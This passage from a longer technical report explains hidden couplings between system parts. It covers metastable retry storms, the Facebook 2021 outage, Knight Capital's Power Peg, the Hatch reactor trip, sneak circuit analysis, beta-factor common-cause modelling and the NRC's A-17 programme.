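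AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition. It also said it would limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. That limit would help even if the next wave of false failures had an unforeseen cause.

### Retries that keep an overload going

The collapse of the lease program illustrates a metastable failure, which persists after its trigger is gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) describes such failures as rare but surprisingly common among widely reported cloud outages. The usual example is a retry storm. A client that gets no answer within a set time resends its request. This helps if the message was lost, but if the answer is late because the server is overloaded, the extra request makes the overload worse.

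*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) simulates a server that can handle 35 requests per time step. Clients send 30 new requests per step, which normally leaves spare capacity, but they also repeat any unanswered request every four steps. In a simplified calculation with these numbers, a new request waits about Q/35 steps when Q requests are already waiting. Clients therefore start adding retries to the load when the queue reaches 4 × 35 = 140 requests, because the wait is then four steps.

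Suppose a surge raises the number of new requests for ten steps and then ends. At 45 new requests per step, the queue grows by 10 per step and reaches 100. At 55, it grows by 20 per step and reaches 200. The table shows what happens after clients return to 30 new requests per step and any retries have started to arrive.

| Queue | Waiting time | Requests arriving per step, including retries | Change in the queue per step |
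|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.9 steps | 30 | Shrinks by 5 |
| 200 | 5.7 steps | 60 | Grows by 25 |
| 300 | 8.6 steps | 90 | Grows by 55 |

After the smaller surge, the queue clears in 20 steps. After the larger one, it keeps growing even though demand has returned to normal, and the server spends more and more of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. Someone who looked only at current demand and the server's capacity would conclude that nothing was wrong.

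One remedy is to cap retries at a share of new requests. With a 10% cap, at most 33 requests arrive per step and the queue shrinks, but a 20% cap allows 36, which is still too many. The right cap therefore depends on the server's spare capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues find that the failure also disappears if clients wait longer after each attempt, or if the server puts original requests ahead of retries. They prefer putting original requests first because it avoids the extra delay. Incident reports repeatedly show that only drastic steps, such as a restart, end a failure already under way, and AWS had to restart its lease program.

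Farahbakhsh and colleagues trace the underlying fault to the way components are combined. Each component tries to stabilise itself after a disturbance and destabilises another in the process. The client's retry and the server's first-come, first-served queue are both reasonable on their own. The result can also be oscillation rather than overload, as at a large gaming platform where the number of active servers kept swinging up and down.

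Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations and found that retries sustained more than half of them (summarised in *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, 2026). According to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026), at least 4 of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable. Neither count comes from a random sample, so they show that the problem recurs at well-run companies but not how likely it is. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* also reproduces the effect on software that serves a language model. After a short burst of traffic, requests fell to 60% of estimated capacity, but retries kept refilling the queue and the system did not recover during the 720-second test. In *CSnake*, Qian, Tan and Zhang (2026) inject faults to look for such self-sustaining failures.

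### How Facebook's name servers disappeared

On 4 October 2021, at about 15:39 UTC, Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram stopped working around the world. Facebook (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the private fibre-optic network linking all its data centres. According to BTW Media's account of the company's explanation, the outage began during routine maintenance with a command meant only to assess available capacity. The command took the backbone down. Facebook had a tool for auditing such commands, but a bug in the tool let this one through.

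An automatic rule then cut Facebook's name servers off from the internet. These servers answer DNS queries for the company's sites. They also use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce the routes by which other networks can reach them. If a name server loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws its announcement. This is useful when only one name server has a bad connection, because queries go to another that still works. That day they all lost contact at once, so they all withdrew their announcements. The servers were still running, but no one outside Facebook's network could reach them.

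The rule treated a failure of the whole backbone as a local fault at each name server. Keeping the routes would probably not have restored the services, because the data centres behind them were still unreachable, but it might have spared other companies some trouble. The Stack reported that a flood of queries for the missing sites affected public DNS services much as a deliberate attack would.

The repair tools' dependence on the network mattered more for recovery. Engineering Playbook's *Facebook 2021* explains that the internal tools engineers would normally have used relied on the network that had gone down, so they had to enter a data centre in person to reverse the change. The outage lasted almost six hours, according to ThousandEyes. AWS had a milder form of this problem in 2025, when its engineers had to repair some internal tools before they could continue the recovery.

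People can use a repair tool for years without noticing that it depends on the network it repairs, since small faults leave enough of the network working for the tool to run. To reveal the dependency, a test has to take down the network and the tools together, which few companies would want to try on a live system.

### The flag that woke old code at Knight Capital

The factory gave tank A a new use and left the old controller in place. In 2012, Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, did something similar with a flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, reconstructed the history in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

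Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders for exchanges and other trading centres. The flag had originally activated a function called Power Peg, which kept sending child orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the router and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, Power Peg, if activated, would keep sending child orders even after the customer's order was complete.

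In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code was supposed to replace Power Peg and reused its flag. A technician installing the code missed one of the router's eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

Trading under the programme began on 1 August. Seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag activated Power Peg. Power Peg responded to 212 customer orders by sending millions of child orders in about 45 minutes, resulting in 4 million trades in 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million.

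While looking for the cause, staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse. Reverting to an earlier version is usually safe, but this one contained Power Peg, so orders reaching those servers activated it too.

The SEC correctly notes that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the whole event. Missing the server was an ordinary human error, but it cost so much because the flag had two meanings. If Knight had picked a new flag, the eighth server would presumably have ignored it, and 212 orders might not have entered the programme.

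Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". These could have warned staff of the problem, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them. The unwanted shares also piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected this limit to anything that could stop orders. Such a connection would have stopped trading early without anyone having to understand Power Peg. The SEC also criticised Knight for not having a control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it.

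Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks generated live price quotes from leftover test data. It fixed that system but did not consider more broadly how to stop erroneous orders. In 2013, it agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges (SEC, 2013).

### An office computer and a reactor at Hatch

On 7 March 2008, an engineer installed a software update on a computer in the business network of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia. The plant's second reactor then automatically shut down for 48 hours, according to the Washington Post story *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown* (Krebs, 2008). The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the plant's main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise data between the two. When the computer restarted, it reset the control system's data, according to a passage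 of the story quoted in Garabito's *Software Update Shuts Down Nuclear Power Plant*. The safety systems treated the missing data as a drop in the cooling water.

The NRC's *Event Notification Report for March 10, 2008* (2008) shows that the water level did fall, contrary to what this version suggests. The plant had lost its feedwater, which replaces water as it boils away, and the reactor tripped at 2:46 p.m. because the level in the vessel was low. The level kept falling to about 1.5 metres below the gauge's zero mark, still more than two metres above the top of the fuel. Emergency systems started automatically and restored it. The plant filed this notice the same afternoon, while the cause of the feedwater loss was still under investigation, and the notice does not mention the computer.

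Both accounts may be right about different stages. Part of the control system could have treated the reset data as low water and cut off the feedwater, so the false reading would then have caused a real drop in the reactor's water level. The published details are too sparse to confirm this.

In either version, people seem to have assumed that the business computer only monitored the plant, but synchronisation can write data as well as read it. A shutdown was the safe response, though the reactor still needed its emergency water supply. The company then physically removed the connections between the control and business systems, according to an IEEE Spectrum item reposted by Media Monarchy as *software update brings down nuclear power plant* (2008). Physical separation, unlike a network rule, does not depend on the state of either system's software.

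### How common such failures are

At Google, a monitor that was no longer registered kept reporting that the system handling user identities was using zero resources. The zero reflected missing data, but an automatic quota system treated it as the expected load and cut the resources available to the identity system. The resulting outage affected YouTube and Gmail.

In *Fail through the Cracks*, Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023) use this case to introduce "cross-system interaction failures", in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification and the cause is a discrepancy between them. To find out how common these failures are, they read public reports on 20 recent incidents in Google's cloud, 20 in Microsoft's, and all 15 for which AWS had published a summary. They attributed 11 of the 55 incidents (20%) to cross-system interactions. These 11 lasted between 10 minutes and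 19 hours, with a median of 106 minutes, and 8 of them also impaired external services. Only four of the reports mentioned changes to the code where the systems met.

Because public reports rarely give technical detail, the researchers also studied seven open-source programs that companies often run together. They collected 1,428 serious, resolved problems whose title or summary named at least two of the programs, and read a random sample of 360. They found 120 cross-system interaction failures, a third of the sample, although the figure in the paper's summary is 37%. This share does not apply to software failures in general, because the search selected only problems that named at least two of the programs.

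Of the 120 cases, 51% involved the exchange of data, 32% configuration and monitoring, and 17% control functions such as scheduling and resource allocation. Earlier studies of cloud bugs had found control functions to be more prominent. In one data case, a storage system reported the size of compressed files as −1, and the program reading them rejected any negative size. In one control case, a program requested computing resources from another every half second. It was written to expect an immediate response, which the other program did not guarantee. When responses took longer than half a second, the first program repeated all its outstanding requests and added new ones, until it had requested more than 4,000 units.

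Most of the failures (74%) showed up as crashes, so they were noticeable. In 42% of cases, developers fixed the problem by adding a check or error handling, but Tang and colleagues observe that common fixes leave the error-prone interaction in place.

Their definition is narrower than that of a hidden coupling. It excludes cases in which one system simply goes down and the systems that depend on it fail as a result, so much of the damage from AWS's empty record would not count. It also excludes programs that compete for the same hardware. The 20% is therefore probably a low estimate of how often unrecognised dependencies contribute to major cloud incidents. It is also a rough estimate, because it is based on only 55 incidents and the reports are often sketchy.

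In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun (2024) expect the problem to grow because companies are splitting their software into smaller, simpler services that interact in more complex ways. In *Who Watches the Watchers?*, Gu, Tang and colleagues examine 412 real failures in "operators", programs that automate the laborious work of managing cloud applications. They find that operators largely prevent human mistakes, but that their own reliability now has an unprecedented effect on the applications they manage.

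## Tracing every path with sneak circuit analysis

In the software failures that Tang and colleagues collected, each program behaved correctly by its own specification. Engineers who wired rockets in the 1960s had met the same problem in circuits, which could do something nobody wanted even though every part worked. Sneak circuit analysis is a method for finding such behaviour in advance. An analyst traces every route along which current could flow, whether or not the designer intended it, then works out which switch settings would let current take each route and what it would do.

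The US Naval Sea Systems Command's 1980 *Contracting and Management Guide for Sneak Circuit Analysis (SCA)* defines a sneak circuit as an unexpected path or flow of logic that, under certain conditions, can start an unwanted function or block a wanted one. The path can run through hardware, software, an operator's actions or a mix of these. Unlike the NRC's systems interactions, a sneak circuit does not start with a failure, so the factory's two tanks can count as one.

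### A radio that plays with the ignition off

Naval Sea Systems Command gives the example of a car whose ignition is off but whose radio switch is on. When the driver turns on the hazard switch and presses the brake pedal, the radio powers up with each flash of the brake lights.

The following wiring would produce this behaviour. The battery feeds a junction through the ignition switch. One wire runs from the junction to the radio, and another runs through the brake pedal's switch to the brake lights. The hazard switch connects the battery to the same lights through a flasher, bypassing the ignition so that a parked car can still show a warning.

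| Route of the current | What it powers | Intended? |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, ignition switch, junction, radio, ground | Radio | Yes |
| Battery, ignition switch, junction, brake pedal switch, brake lights, ground | Brake lights, steadily | Yes |
| Battery, hazard switch, flasher, brake lights, ground | Brake lights, flashing | Yes |
| Battery, hazard switch, flasher, brake pedal switch, junction, radio, ground | Radio, in pulses | No |

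A closed switch conducts in both directions, so on the unintended route, current runs backwards through the brake pedal switch, from the lights to the junction and on to the radio. The open ignition switch no longer isolates the radio from the battery.

Four switches allow 16 combinations, and the fault appears in only one, when the ignition is off and the other three switches are on. A mechanic who tested the radio, the brake lights and the hazard lights one at a time would find they all worked.

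One remedy is a diode, which lets current through in only one direction. An engineer can place it between the junction and the brake pedal switch, pointing towards the lights. Current from the ignition still reaches the brake lights, and the hazard switch still makes them flash, but current from the flasher can't get back to the junction. The diode slightly lowers the voltage at the lights. Alternatively, the engineer can connect the pedal switch directly to the battery, which removes the shared junction. The brake lights would then also work with the ignition off, though somebody may have wanted them to work only with it on.

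*Sneak Circuit Analysis for the Common Man* (Miller, 1989), a manual for the US Air Force, describes a more dangerous circuit of the same shape. An aircraft's normal switch for the cargo door gets its power through a contact that closes only when the landing gear is down. An emergency switch bypasses that contact. If both switches are closed while the gear is up, current flows backwards through the normal switch and lowers the landing gear. Miller's fix is a diode in series with the normal switch.

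### The four-inch flight

On 21 November 1960, NASA tried to launch Mercury-Redstone 1, an uncrewed test of the rocket and capsule that would later carry astronauts. The engine shut down almost as soon as the rocket began to move, and the rocket rose four or five inches and settled back onto its fins. The capsule's escape rocket then flew off without the capsule, and the parachutes came out and fell down the side of the booster.

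*MR-1*, a chapter of NASA's history of the Mercury project, reproduces the explanation that engineers gave two days later but had not yet tested. A plug in the rocket's tail had two prongs, and one came out about half an inch before the other. If the rocket was no longer grounded during the resulting 21-millisecond gap, a relay could close and send the signal for a normal engine cutoff. Later investigation put the gap at about 29 milliseconds and showed that the cables had separated in the wrong order. The control cable should have come out first, but it was a longer one made for the military Redstone missile, so the cable that carried power and the ground connection came out before it.

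Boeing's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Handbook* (1970) uses a simplified launch circuit to show how losing a ground connection can stop an engine. Current for the "engine on" relay normally flows through the relay's coil to a junction, then to ground through the first umbilical, a cable that separates at liftoff. The coil of the "engine off" relay joins the same junction. Its other end leads through a second umbilical to the abort switch, which grounds it except during an abort so that stray voltages can't shut down the engine. If the first umbilical separates before the second, current from the "engine on" coil can reach ground only by flowing backwards through the "engine off" coil and the abort switch. This closes the "engine off" relay and stops the engine.

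The flaw in the Redstone had probably stayed hidden because the military missiles were lighter and left the pad faster, so the gap between the two disconnections was too short for the relay to close. Checks before launch could not reveal it either, because the rocket was grounded on the pad and the flaw appeared only when it was ungrounded.

The capsule's automation then acted on the false signal. The escape rocket is no longer needed after a normal cutoff, so the capsule discarded it and began the landing sequence. The main parachute bore no weight, which the system treated as a failure, so it released the reserve parachute.

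NASA added a ground cable long enough to stay connected until every other plug was out. It also changed the circuit so that a normal cutoff signal could not reach the capsule during the first 130 seconds of thrust. The cable removed one known path, while the time limit protected the capsule against an early cutoff signal from any cause, even one nobody had identified.

### From wiring lists to a report

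Engineers found the Redstone's path after it had stopped a launch. To find such paths beforehand, they needed a procedure that did not depend on someone happening to notice the right combination. NASA's *Sneak Circuit Analysis Guideline for Electro-Mechanical Systems* (1995) and Boeing's handbook describe largely the same steps:

1. Collect data on the wiring as built, including detailed circuit diagrams and lists of every wire and pin. Boeing warns that summary diagrams may omit connections that matter.
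2. Redraw the wiring as network trees, with power at the top and ground at the bottom. Keep the power sources, junctions, switches, diodes, loads and grounds, and leave out details such as wire and plug numbers. Draw any plug that separates in normal operation as a switch.
3. Find the basic patterns in each tree and assign every junction, or node, to the patterns it belongs to.
4. Ask the clue questions for each pattern. A clue is a question that past sneak circuits have taught analysts to ask.
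5. Look for links between trees. A relay's coil may be in one tree and the contacts it moves in another, with no wire between them.
6. Verify each suspected problem against the latest drawings, the equipment itself and the way people operate it.
7. Report the path, its effect on the whole system and a recommended correction.

In step 2, the analyst draws every switch as closed in all its positions at once. This is physically impossible for many switches, but it shows every conceivable path. The analyst later opens switches selectively to remove paths that need an impossible setting. Starting from the normal settings would show only the paths the designer had in mind.

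Redrawing can also put a circuit that was spread over many pages onto one small sheet. The car's unintended route would be hard to see if the lights and the radio were on separate diagrams.

NASA names five patterns. The questions in this table adapt some of Boeing's clues:

| Pattern | Layout | Example of a question |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | One supply and one load, without branches | Does the switch's label name everything that the switch controls? |
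| Power dome | Two or more supplies meet at a node | Can a switch connect supplies of different voltages? |
| Ground dome | Two or more routes lead from a node to ground | Can the ground points be at different voltages? |
| Combination dome | Several supplies and several routes to ground meet at a node | Can two controls give opposite commands at the same time? |
| H | A crossbar joins two nodes, each with its own supply and its own route to ground | Can the current in the crossbar reverse? |

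### Why the H pattern causes the most trouble

According to NASA, the H pattern accounts for almost half of critical sneak circuits, and its list has more than 60 clues. NASA attributes this mainly to the pattern's number of supplies, returns, loads and switches. It does not say how many cases the share is based on, so "almost half" is more useful as a guide to where analysts should look than as a measured frequency.

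The car's wiring forms an H. The ignition switch and the hazard switch are in the two upper legs, the radio and the brake lights are in the two lower legs, and the brake pedal switch is the crossbar. Current can flow straight down either side or across the bar in either direction, which makes four routes from supply to ground. The designer wanted only three of them, but an ordinary switch conducts in both directions, so the fourth is also possible.

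Boeing explains that in the simple domes, each branch always leads towards either power or ground, regardless of the switch positions. The crossbar of an H can lead towards either one, depending on the switches. The pedal switch carries current from the radio's side to the lights when the ignition is on, but it can carry current the other way when only the hazard switch is on. Checking that the crossbar works in the intended direction does not check the reverse path, which may connect two subsystems that different people designed.

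In both the launch circuit and the cargo door, the crossbar included a part that somebody had installed for one function but that carried current for another.

### Four kinds of sneak condition

Current on an unexpected route is only one of the problems that analysts look for. Boeing, the Navy and NASA all use the same four categories:

- A sneak path lets current, energy or logic flow along an unexpected route, as in the car.
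- Sneak timing makes events happen at an unexpected time or in a conflicting order. Boeing describes a motor-driven switch that cycles continuously because two independent controls tell it to turn on and off at once.
- A sneak indication is a false or ambiguous display. In one of Boeing's examples, a lamp lights when either of two valves closes, so it can't confirm that both have closed.
- A sneak label names a control wrongly or incompletely, which can lead an operator to use the wrong one. Boeing shows two circuit breakers whose labels each name only part of a system, although either breaker can power all of it.

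The race between Amazon's Enactors fits the description of sneak timing, and the valve light at Three Mile Island was a sneak indication. Someone who trusted the labels on Boeing's breakers might open one and start work on the labeled circuit while its wires were still live. Sneak indications and labels cause harm through a person's response, much like the NRC's induced human intervention. They can also contribute to mode confusion, in which an operator is wrong about which mode an automatic system is in.

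### What analysts found on Apollo

NASA started a sneak circuit analysis of the Apollo spacecraft in early 1968 because it had come to see sneak circuits as hidden defects that could destroy equipment and endanger astronauts. By July 1970, Boeing had found more than 60 of them, along with many errors in the circuit diagrams. NASA later used the method on the Skylab space station and the space shuttle.

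The Apollo figure shows that the method could find problems in a design that many engineers had already examined, but not what share of the design's sneak circuits Boeing found or how many would have caused harm. Naval Sea Systems Command says it is virtually impossible to tell whether an analysis has found all or nearly all of the sneak circuits.

Changes to the crew's procedures could have prevented most of the Apollo cases. Such changes are cheap and quick, but they leave the path in place, as the administrative remedy at Arkansas did.

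Tests cannot replace the analysis, because they usually confirm that intended functions occur under chosen conditions. Repeating a test will never reveal a fault that needs a combination of inputs the test omits. The Navy adds that connecting test equipment can create a sneak circuit. A connection can also hide one, as the ground connection did on the Redstone's launch pad.

### Fluids, data and software

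Analysts have extended the method to hydraulic and pneumatic systems, since pipes have branches, valves and sources much as wiring does. The most general version is *Sneak analysis* (2010) from ECSS, the body that writes common standards for European space projects. It covers unexpected paths for mass, energy, data or logic. The analyst chooses targets, which are items whose unwanted activation or blocking could cause harm, and sources, which contain mass, energy or data. The analyst then traces the paths between them.

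ECSS divides clues into three classes. Path clues concern only the relation between source and target, such as whether the target can be off while the source is on. The second class concerns how a component on the path affects the flow, such as whether a temporary path can exist while a switch is changing position. A similar question about the valves at Davis-Besse could have shown that the tank and the dry sump were connected while both sets of valves were open. The third class concerns single components, such as whether a designer has considered a chip's maximum frequency.

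In the factory, tank A is a source and tank B is a target. Since analysts draw every valve as open, they would immediately see the pipe between the tanks as a path. They would then look for anything that can open the valve, and find the controller. But they would recognise the danger only if they knew that A now held rinse water, because the drawing of the pipes would be the same whether the water was clean or contaminated.

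For software, analysts compare a program's flow diagram with patterns from programs with known sneak paths. According to Naval Sea Systems Command, the method can find loops that never resolve, unreachable code, and unused ways into or out of a subroutine. Knight's Power Peg was more dangerous than unreachable code because a flag could still activate it. A search of all paths through the router would have included it if the analyst had examined the code on every server. The Navy already expected better programming practices, compilers and independent checks to reduce the need for a separate software analysis.

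ECSS first issued the European document in 1997 and reissued it in 2010 as a technical memorandum, which gives useful information but sets no binding rules. ECSS does not consider such memoranda suitable for direct use in contracts, although a customer and a supplier can agree to require an analysis.

### What the method can miss

A complete analysis takes a lot of skilled work. NASA recommends it only where the potential for a hazard is high. If money is short, the Navy suggests limiting it to a few critical subsystems or to the connections between subsystems. The connections are probably the better choice for finding hidden couplings, because a path that begins outside a critical subsystem may not appear in an analysis of that subsystem alone. The Navy also considers it generally inappropriate for several subcontractors to each analyse their own part, since nobody would then see the whole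 system.

Timing adds to the expense because the analyst needs accurate drawings of the finished design, and by the time they exist, changes are costly. An analysis of earlier drawings may not match the system that gets built. Later wiring changes can also invalidate results that were correct at the time.

Even accurate drawings omit some routes. The Navy's example is an amplifier that oscillates because two of its parts exchange a little energy through stray capacitance. The diagram shows no wire or component for this effect, so the analysis would normally miss it. It would also miss spatial couplings, such as the burst hose above the fuse box.

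The clues come from circuits that have gone wrong before. They let an analyst use decades of other people's experience, but they help less with a new technology or an unfamiliar kind of fault. Boeing published its early clues so that other agencies could use them. But by 1989, according to Miller, contractors considered many clue lists and the software for drawing trees highly proprietary, and the method had become known as a "black art". This secrecy makes the results hard for a customer to judge, so the Navy advises buyers to insist on seeing enough of the trees and worksheets to check what the contractor analysed. ECSS partly addresses the problem by publishing a basic clue list with its procedure.

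The search is also mostly static. An analyst can copy a tree for the normal, backup and emergency modes and mark the live paths in each, but this does not cover every state the system can reach or every order of events. Miller limits the path-finding techniques for switching circuits to logic without memory, whose output depends only on its present inputs. The Navy describes additional simulations and timing analyses for digital systems. These cover more states, but someone still has to choose the conditions.

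The basic method would have missed the fault on Flight 124 because the fault depended on what the unit had recorded about an earlier failure, and because sneak circuit analysis assumes that no component fails. Engineers therefore use it alongside failure modes and effects analysis, which examines the consequences of each component's failure.

### What automated tools changed

At first, Boeing's analysts had to follow each wire from one page of drawings to the next. On Apollo, they wrote a program that traced the wires using the same computer records workers used to make the cables. This reduced copying errors and saved much tedious work, but people still had to examine the resulting trees and ask the clue questions.

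Rome Air Development Center's *Automated Sneak Circuit Analysis Technique* (1990) describes SCAT, a program that the centre, a US Air Force laboratory, developed with the company SoHaR to run on an ordinary personal computer. SCAT read a circuit from commercial design software, found every path that did not cross itself between each chosen supply and return, and picked out branches that could carry current in both directions. It searched directly for the current reversal that makes an H or another pattern dangerous, rather than for the pattern itself. In the car, SCAT's rule would single out the brake pedal switch.

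For a simplified version of the Redstone's launch circuit, SCAT displayed the reverse path through the engine cutoff relay as the first of nine paths. The user then had to decide whether the system could reach the switch settings each path required, and whether the current would do any harm. The program could prompt the user with helpful questions about switch timing and the location of critical loads, but it could not determine what the designers intended.

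SCAT also let designers search for sneak circuits themselves while changes were still cheap, without special training or a contractor's secret clues. To make this practical, its developers restricted it to common problems and to one part of a system at a time, such as a circuit board. It did not trace paths through integrated circuits or cover software. Users had to label every connection to outside power or ground for the search to include it, so the results would omit any they did not know about. The centre still recommended a conventional analysis of the whole system later in the design.

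## Dependent failures and the nuclear industry's search for hidden interactions

Unlike sneak circuit analysis, most safety engineering is concerned with component failures, and guards against them with spares. A spare helps only if it does not fail for the same reason as the component it replaces. In a dependent failure, several components that the designers treated as independent fail for a shared reason. From 1978 to 1989, the NRC's A-17 programme tested whether broad searches of nuclear plants could find the hidden couplings behind some of these failures.

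### Two standard methods and what both can miss

Failure modes and effects analysis works forwards from each component. The analyst lists the ways the component can fail, the possible causes, the effects on other equipment, and what would make the failure rarer or less harmful.

In fault tree analysis, the analyst puts an undesired event at the top of a diagram and works backwards to the failures that could produce it. An AND gate joins failures that must all occur, and an OR gate joins failures that are each sufficient.

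Suppose a plant has two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the reactor. Engineers call each pump, together with its motor and power supply, a train. Write M1 and M2 for failures of the motors, and P1 and P2 for failures of the power supplies. The fault tree then amounts to this:

no cooling = (M1 or P1) and (M2 or P2)

Now suppose that both power supplies depend on the same battery, and that this is the only way they fail. P1 and P2 are then a single event, B:

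no cooling = (M1 or B) and (M2 or B) = B or (M1 and M2)

A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of failures that produces the top event. Here B alone is a minimal cut set, so the second train gives no protection against a dead battery. A computer can do this algebra for thousands of failures, but the analyst has to enter the battery under the same name in both branches. If the drawings show two separate supplies, the analyst will enter two events and the program will treat them as independent. The failure modes worksheet goes wrong in the same way, because the analyst will write next to "pump 1 loses power" that pump 2 takes over.

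*Minutes of CRGR Meeting Number 163* (Jordan, 1989) reproduces a draft of the NRC staff's evaluation of these methods and of the A-17 programme. The staff found that failure modes analysis usually captures only local effects and depends on the analyst's creativity. A fault tree can cover a whole plant, but it includes only the faults that contribute to its chosen top event.

### What a shared cause does to the numbers

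Suppose each train fails on one demand in a thousand, so p = 0.001. If the trains fail independently, both fail with probability p², or 0.000001. To allow for shared causes, many analysts use the beta-factor model, which the reliability engineer Karl Fleming introduced in the 1970s. Beta (β) is the share of a train's failures that disable the other train as well. The rest of its failures are its own:

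both trains fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

If β is 5%, this gives 0.00005 + 0.0000009, or about 0.000051. The two trains therefore fail together about fifty times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

| β | Both trains fail, per million demands | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | The same |
| 0.5% | 6 | 6 times as often |
| 1% | 11 | 11 times as often |
| 5% | 51 | 51 times as often |
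| 10% | 101 | 101 times as often |

The shared term also limits the benefit of adding equipment. A third identical train would cut the independent estimate to one in a billion. But if β is 5% and the shared causes disable all three trains, the estimate that includes shared failures drops only from 51 to 50 in a million. With two trains, making each one twice as reliable cuts the independent estimate to a quarter, but cuts the estimate that includes shared failures only roughly in half. At that point, engineers gain more by reducing what the trains have in common, for example by using pumps of different makes or putting them in different rooms.

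The battery example gives the same result if the battery causes one in twenty of each train's failures. However, an analyst can use β without knowing about the battery, because the factor covers unknown shared causes as well as known ones. This makes the estimate more realistic but does not identify what to repair.

Analysts usually estimate β from failure records by dividing the number of shared failures by the number of all failures. Shared failures are rare, so the estimates are rough. If 2 of 40 recorded failures were shared, the estimate of β is 5%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. In the example, both trains would fail together between 7 and 170 times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

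Pooling records from many plants provides more data, but analysts then have to judge whether an event at one plant could have happened at another with a different layout. Where records are lacking, engineers can use a checklist such as the one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. They score a design on factors such as physical separation and diversity, and the score gives a β between 0.5% and 10%. These values are based largely on expert judgement, so the 5% used here is only a plausible round figure.

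### Searching rooms as well as drawings

A worksheet or fault tree will show that a water pipe runs above a switchboard only if somebody has noticed the pipe. In a plant walkdown, specialists from several disciplines go through the building together to look for such hazards. They see the plant as built, which may differ from the drawings. Tests before start-up complement walkdowns because they can reveal functional couplings, though typically not spatial ones.

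Aircraft makers do something similar in a zonal safety analysis. They divide the aircraft into zones, check the installation in each one, and ask how a failing item could damage others nearby, including parts of unrelated systems. The crash of United Airlines Flight 232 in July 1989 shows why this is needed. The aircraft had three separate hydraulic systems, but all three had lines in the tail, and when the tail engine burst, its fragments disabled all of them.

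ARP4761A (2023), guidance on aircraft safety assessment from the engineering society SAE, describes zonal analysis and adds a cascading effects analysis. The analyst starts with one failure, such as the loss of an electrical supply, and identifies every system it directly affects. The analyst then traces the effects through other systems that depend on those, and assesses the combined result for the aircraft and its crew. The combined assessment is needed because each design team may reasonably rate the loss of its own function as minor, while the pilots would have to cope with all the losses at once. The analyst follows the connections that designers have recorded, so one missing entry can cause later effects to be missed.

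### What the event reports contained

In 1974, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, asked for an examination of unidentified dependencies between plant systems. The NRC began the A-17 programme in May 1978. Its staff later narrowed the scope by excluding failures of identical components caused by shared errors in manufacturing, installation, testing or maintenance, although such errors account for much of what β is meant to cover. They also assumed that operators make no mistakes of their own and respond perfectly to whatever their instruments show. A-17 therefore tested the search for hidden couplings rather than for dependent failures in general.

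As part of the programme, Murphy and colleagues screened more than 4,000 past events, mostly from the reports that plants must file with the NRC. They ran keyword searches for complex events, such as failures of redundant equipment, and examined about 400 results in detail. Of these, 204 met the definition of an adverse systems interaction. They then used what these 204 had in common to guide a second search, examined 500 more events and found another 31. The first search had missed about 13% of the 235 interactions eventually found, and nobody knows how many more a third would have added.

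The researchers sorted the events into 23 categories, placing each event in only one:

| Category | Events |
|---|---|
| Normal or outside power interacts with emergency power | 34 |
| Other spatial dependencies | 30 |
| Conditions after a pipe break distort level readings | 21 |
| Other functional dependencies | 21 |
| Shared support systems or cross-connections | 18 |
| Vapour or gas enters a safety system | 15 |
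| Spatial dependencies in earthquakes | 13 |
| Fire protection degrades safety equipment | 10 |
| Containment fails to seal if coolant escapes while operators are venting the building | 10 |
| The 14 remaining categories, including the accidental switches to an empty sump | 63 |
| Total | 235 |

Electric power probably leads the list because it supplies almost everything. According to the staff's evaluation in Jordan, the power system also has to work in many configurations, and a number of significant events happened during abnormal, temporary ones. Plants often ran non-safety equipment from safety supplies and relied on breakers or transformers to isolate faults, but some of these devices did not stop every kind of fault.

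The two "other" categories contain 51 events, more than a fifth of the total, which fitted no common pattern.

In one of the events, while the plant was shut down, nitrogen filled the space above the water in the pressuriser, the vessel that controls the reactor's pressure. The same nitrogen system served tanks of emergency cooling water. The connection was intended during shutdown, but at power it could have let reactor coolant escape into the nitrogen system or burst equipment on the other side. Like the factory's tanks, the two systems had to be isolated in some states but not in others.

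Only 95 of the 235 events had happened, and almost all of those were discovered because something went wrong in operation. The other 140 were potential events, in which people found the dependency before anything triggered it. That figure overstates how many separate problems were found early, because Murphy and colleagues counted a shared design problem once for each plant that reported it. One warning from the manufacturer Westinghouse about its charging pumps accounts for five entries.

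Functional couplings made up 135 of the events and spatial couplings 96. Only four events involved an operator misled by the plant, as also happened at Three Mile Island. Murphy and colleagues warn against concluding that such cases are unimportant, because stress makes these errors more likely in severe accidents, and the records contain few severe accidents.

### Searches of whole plants

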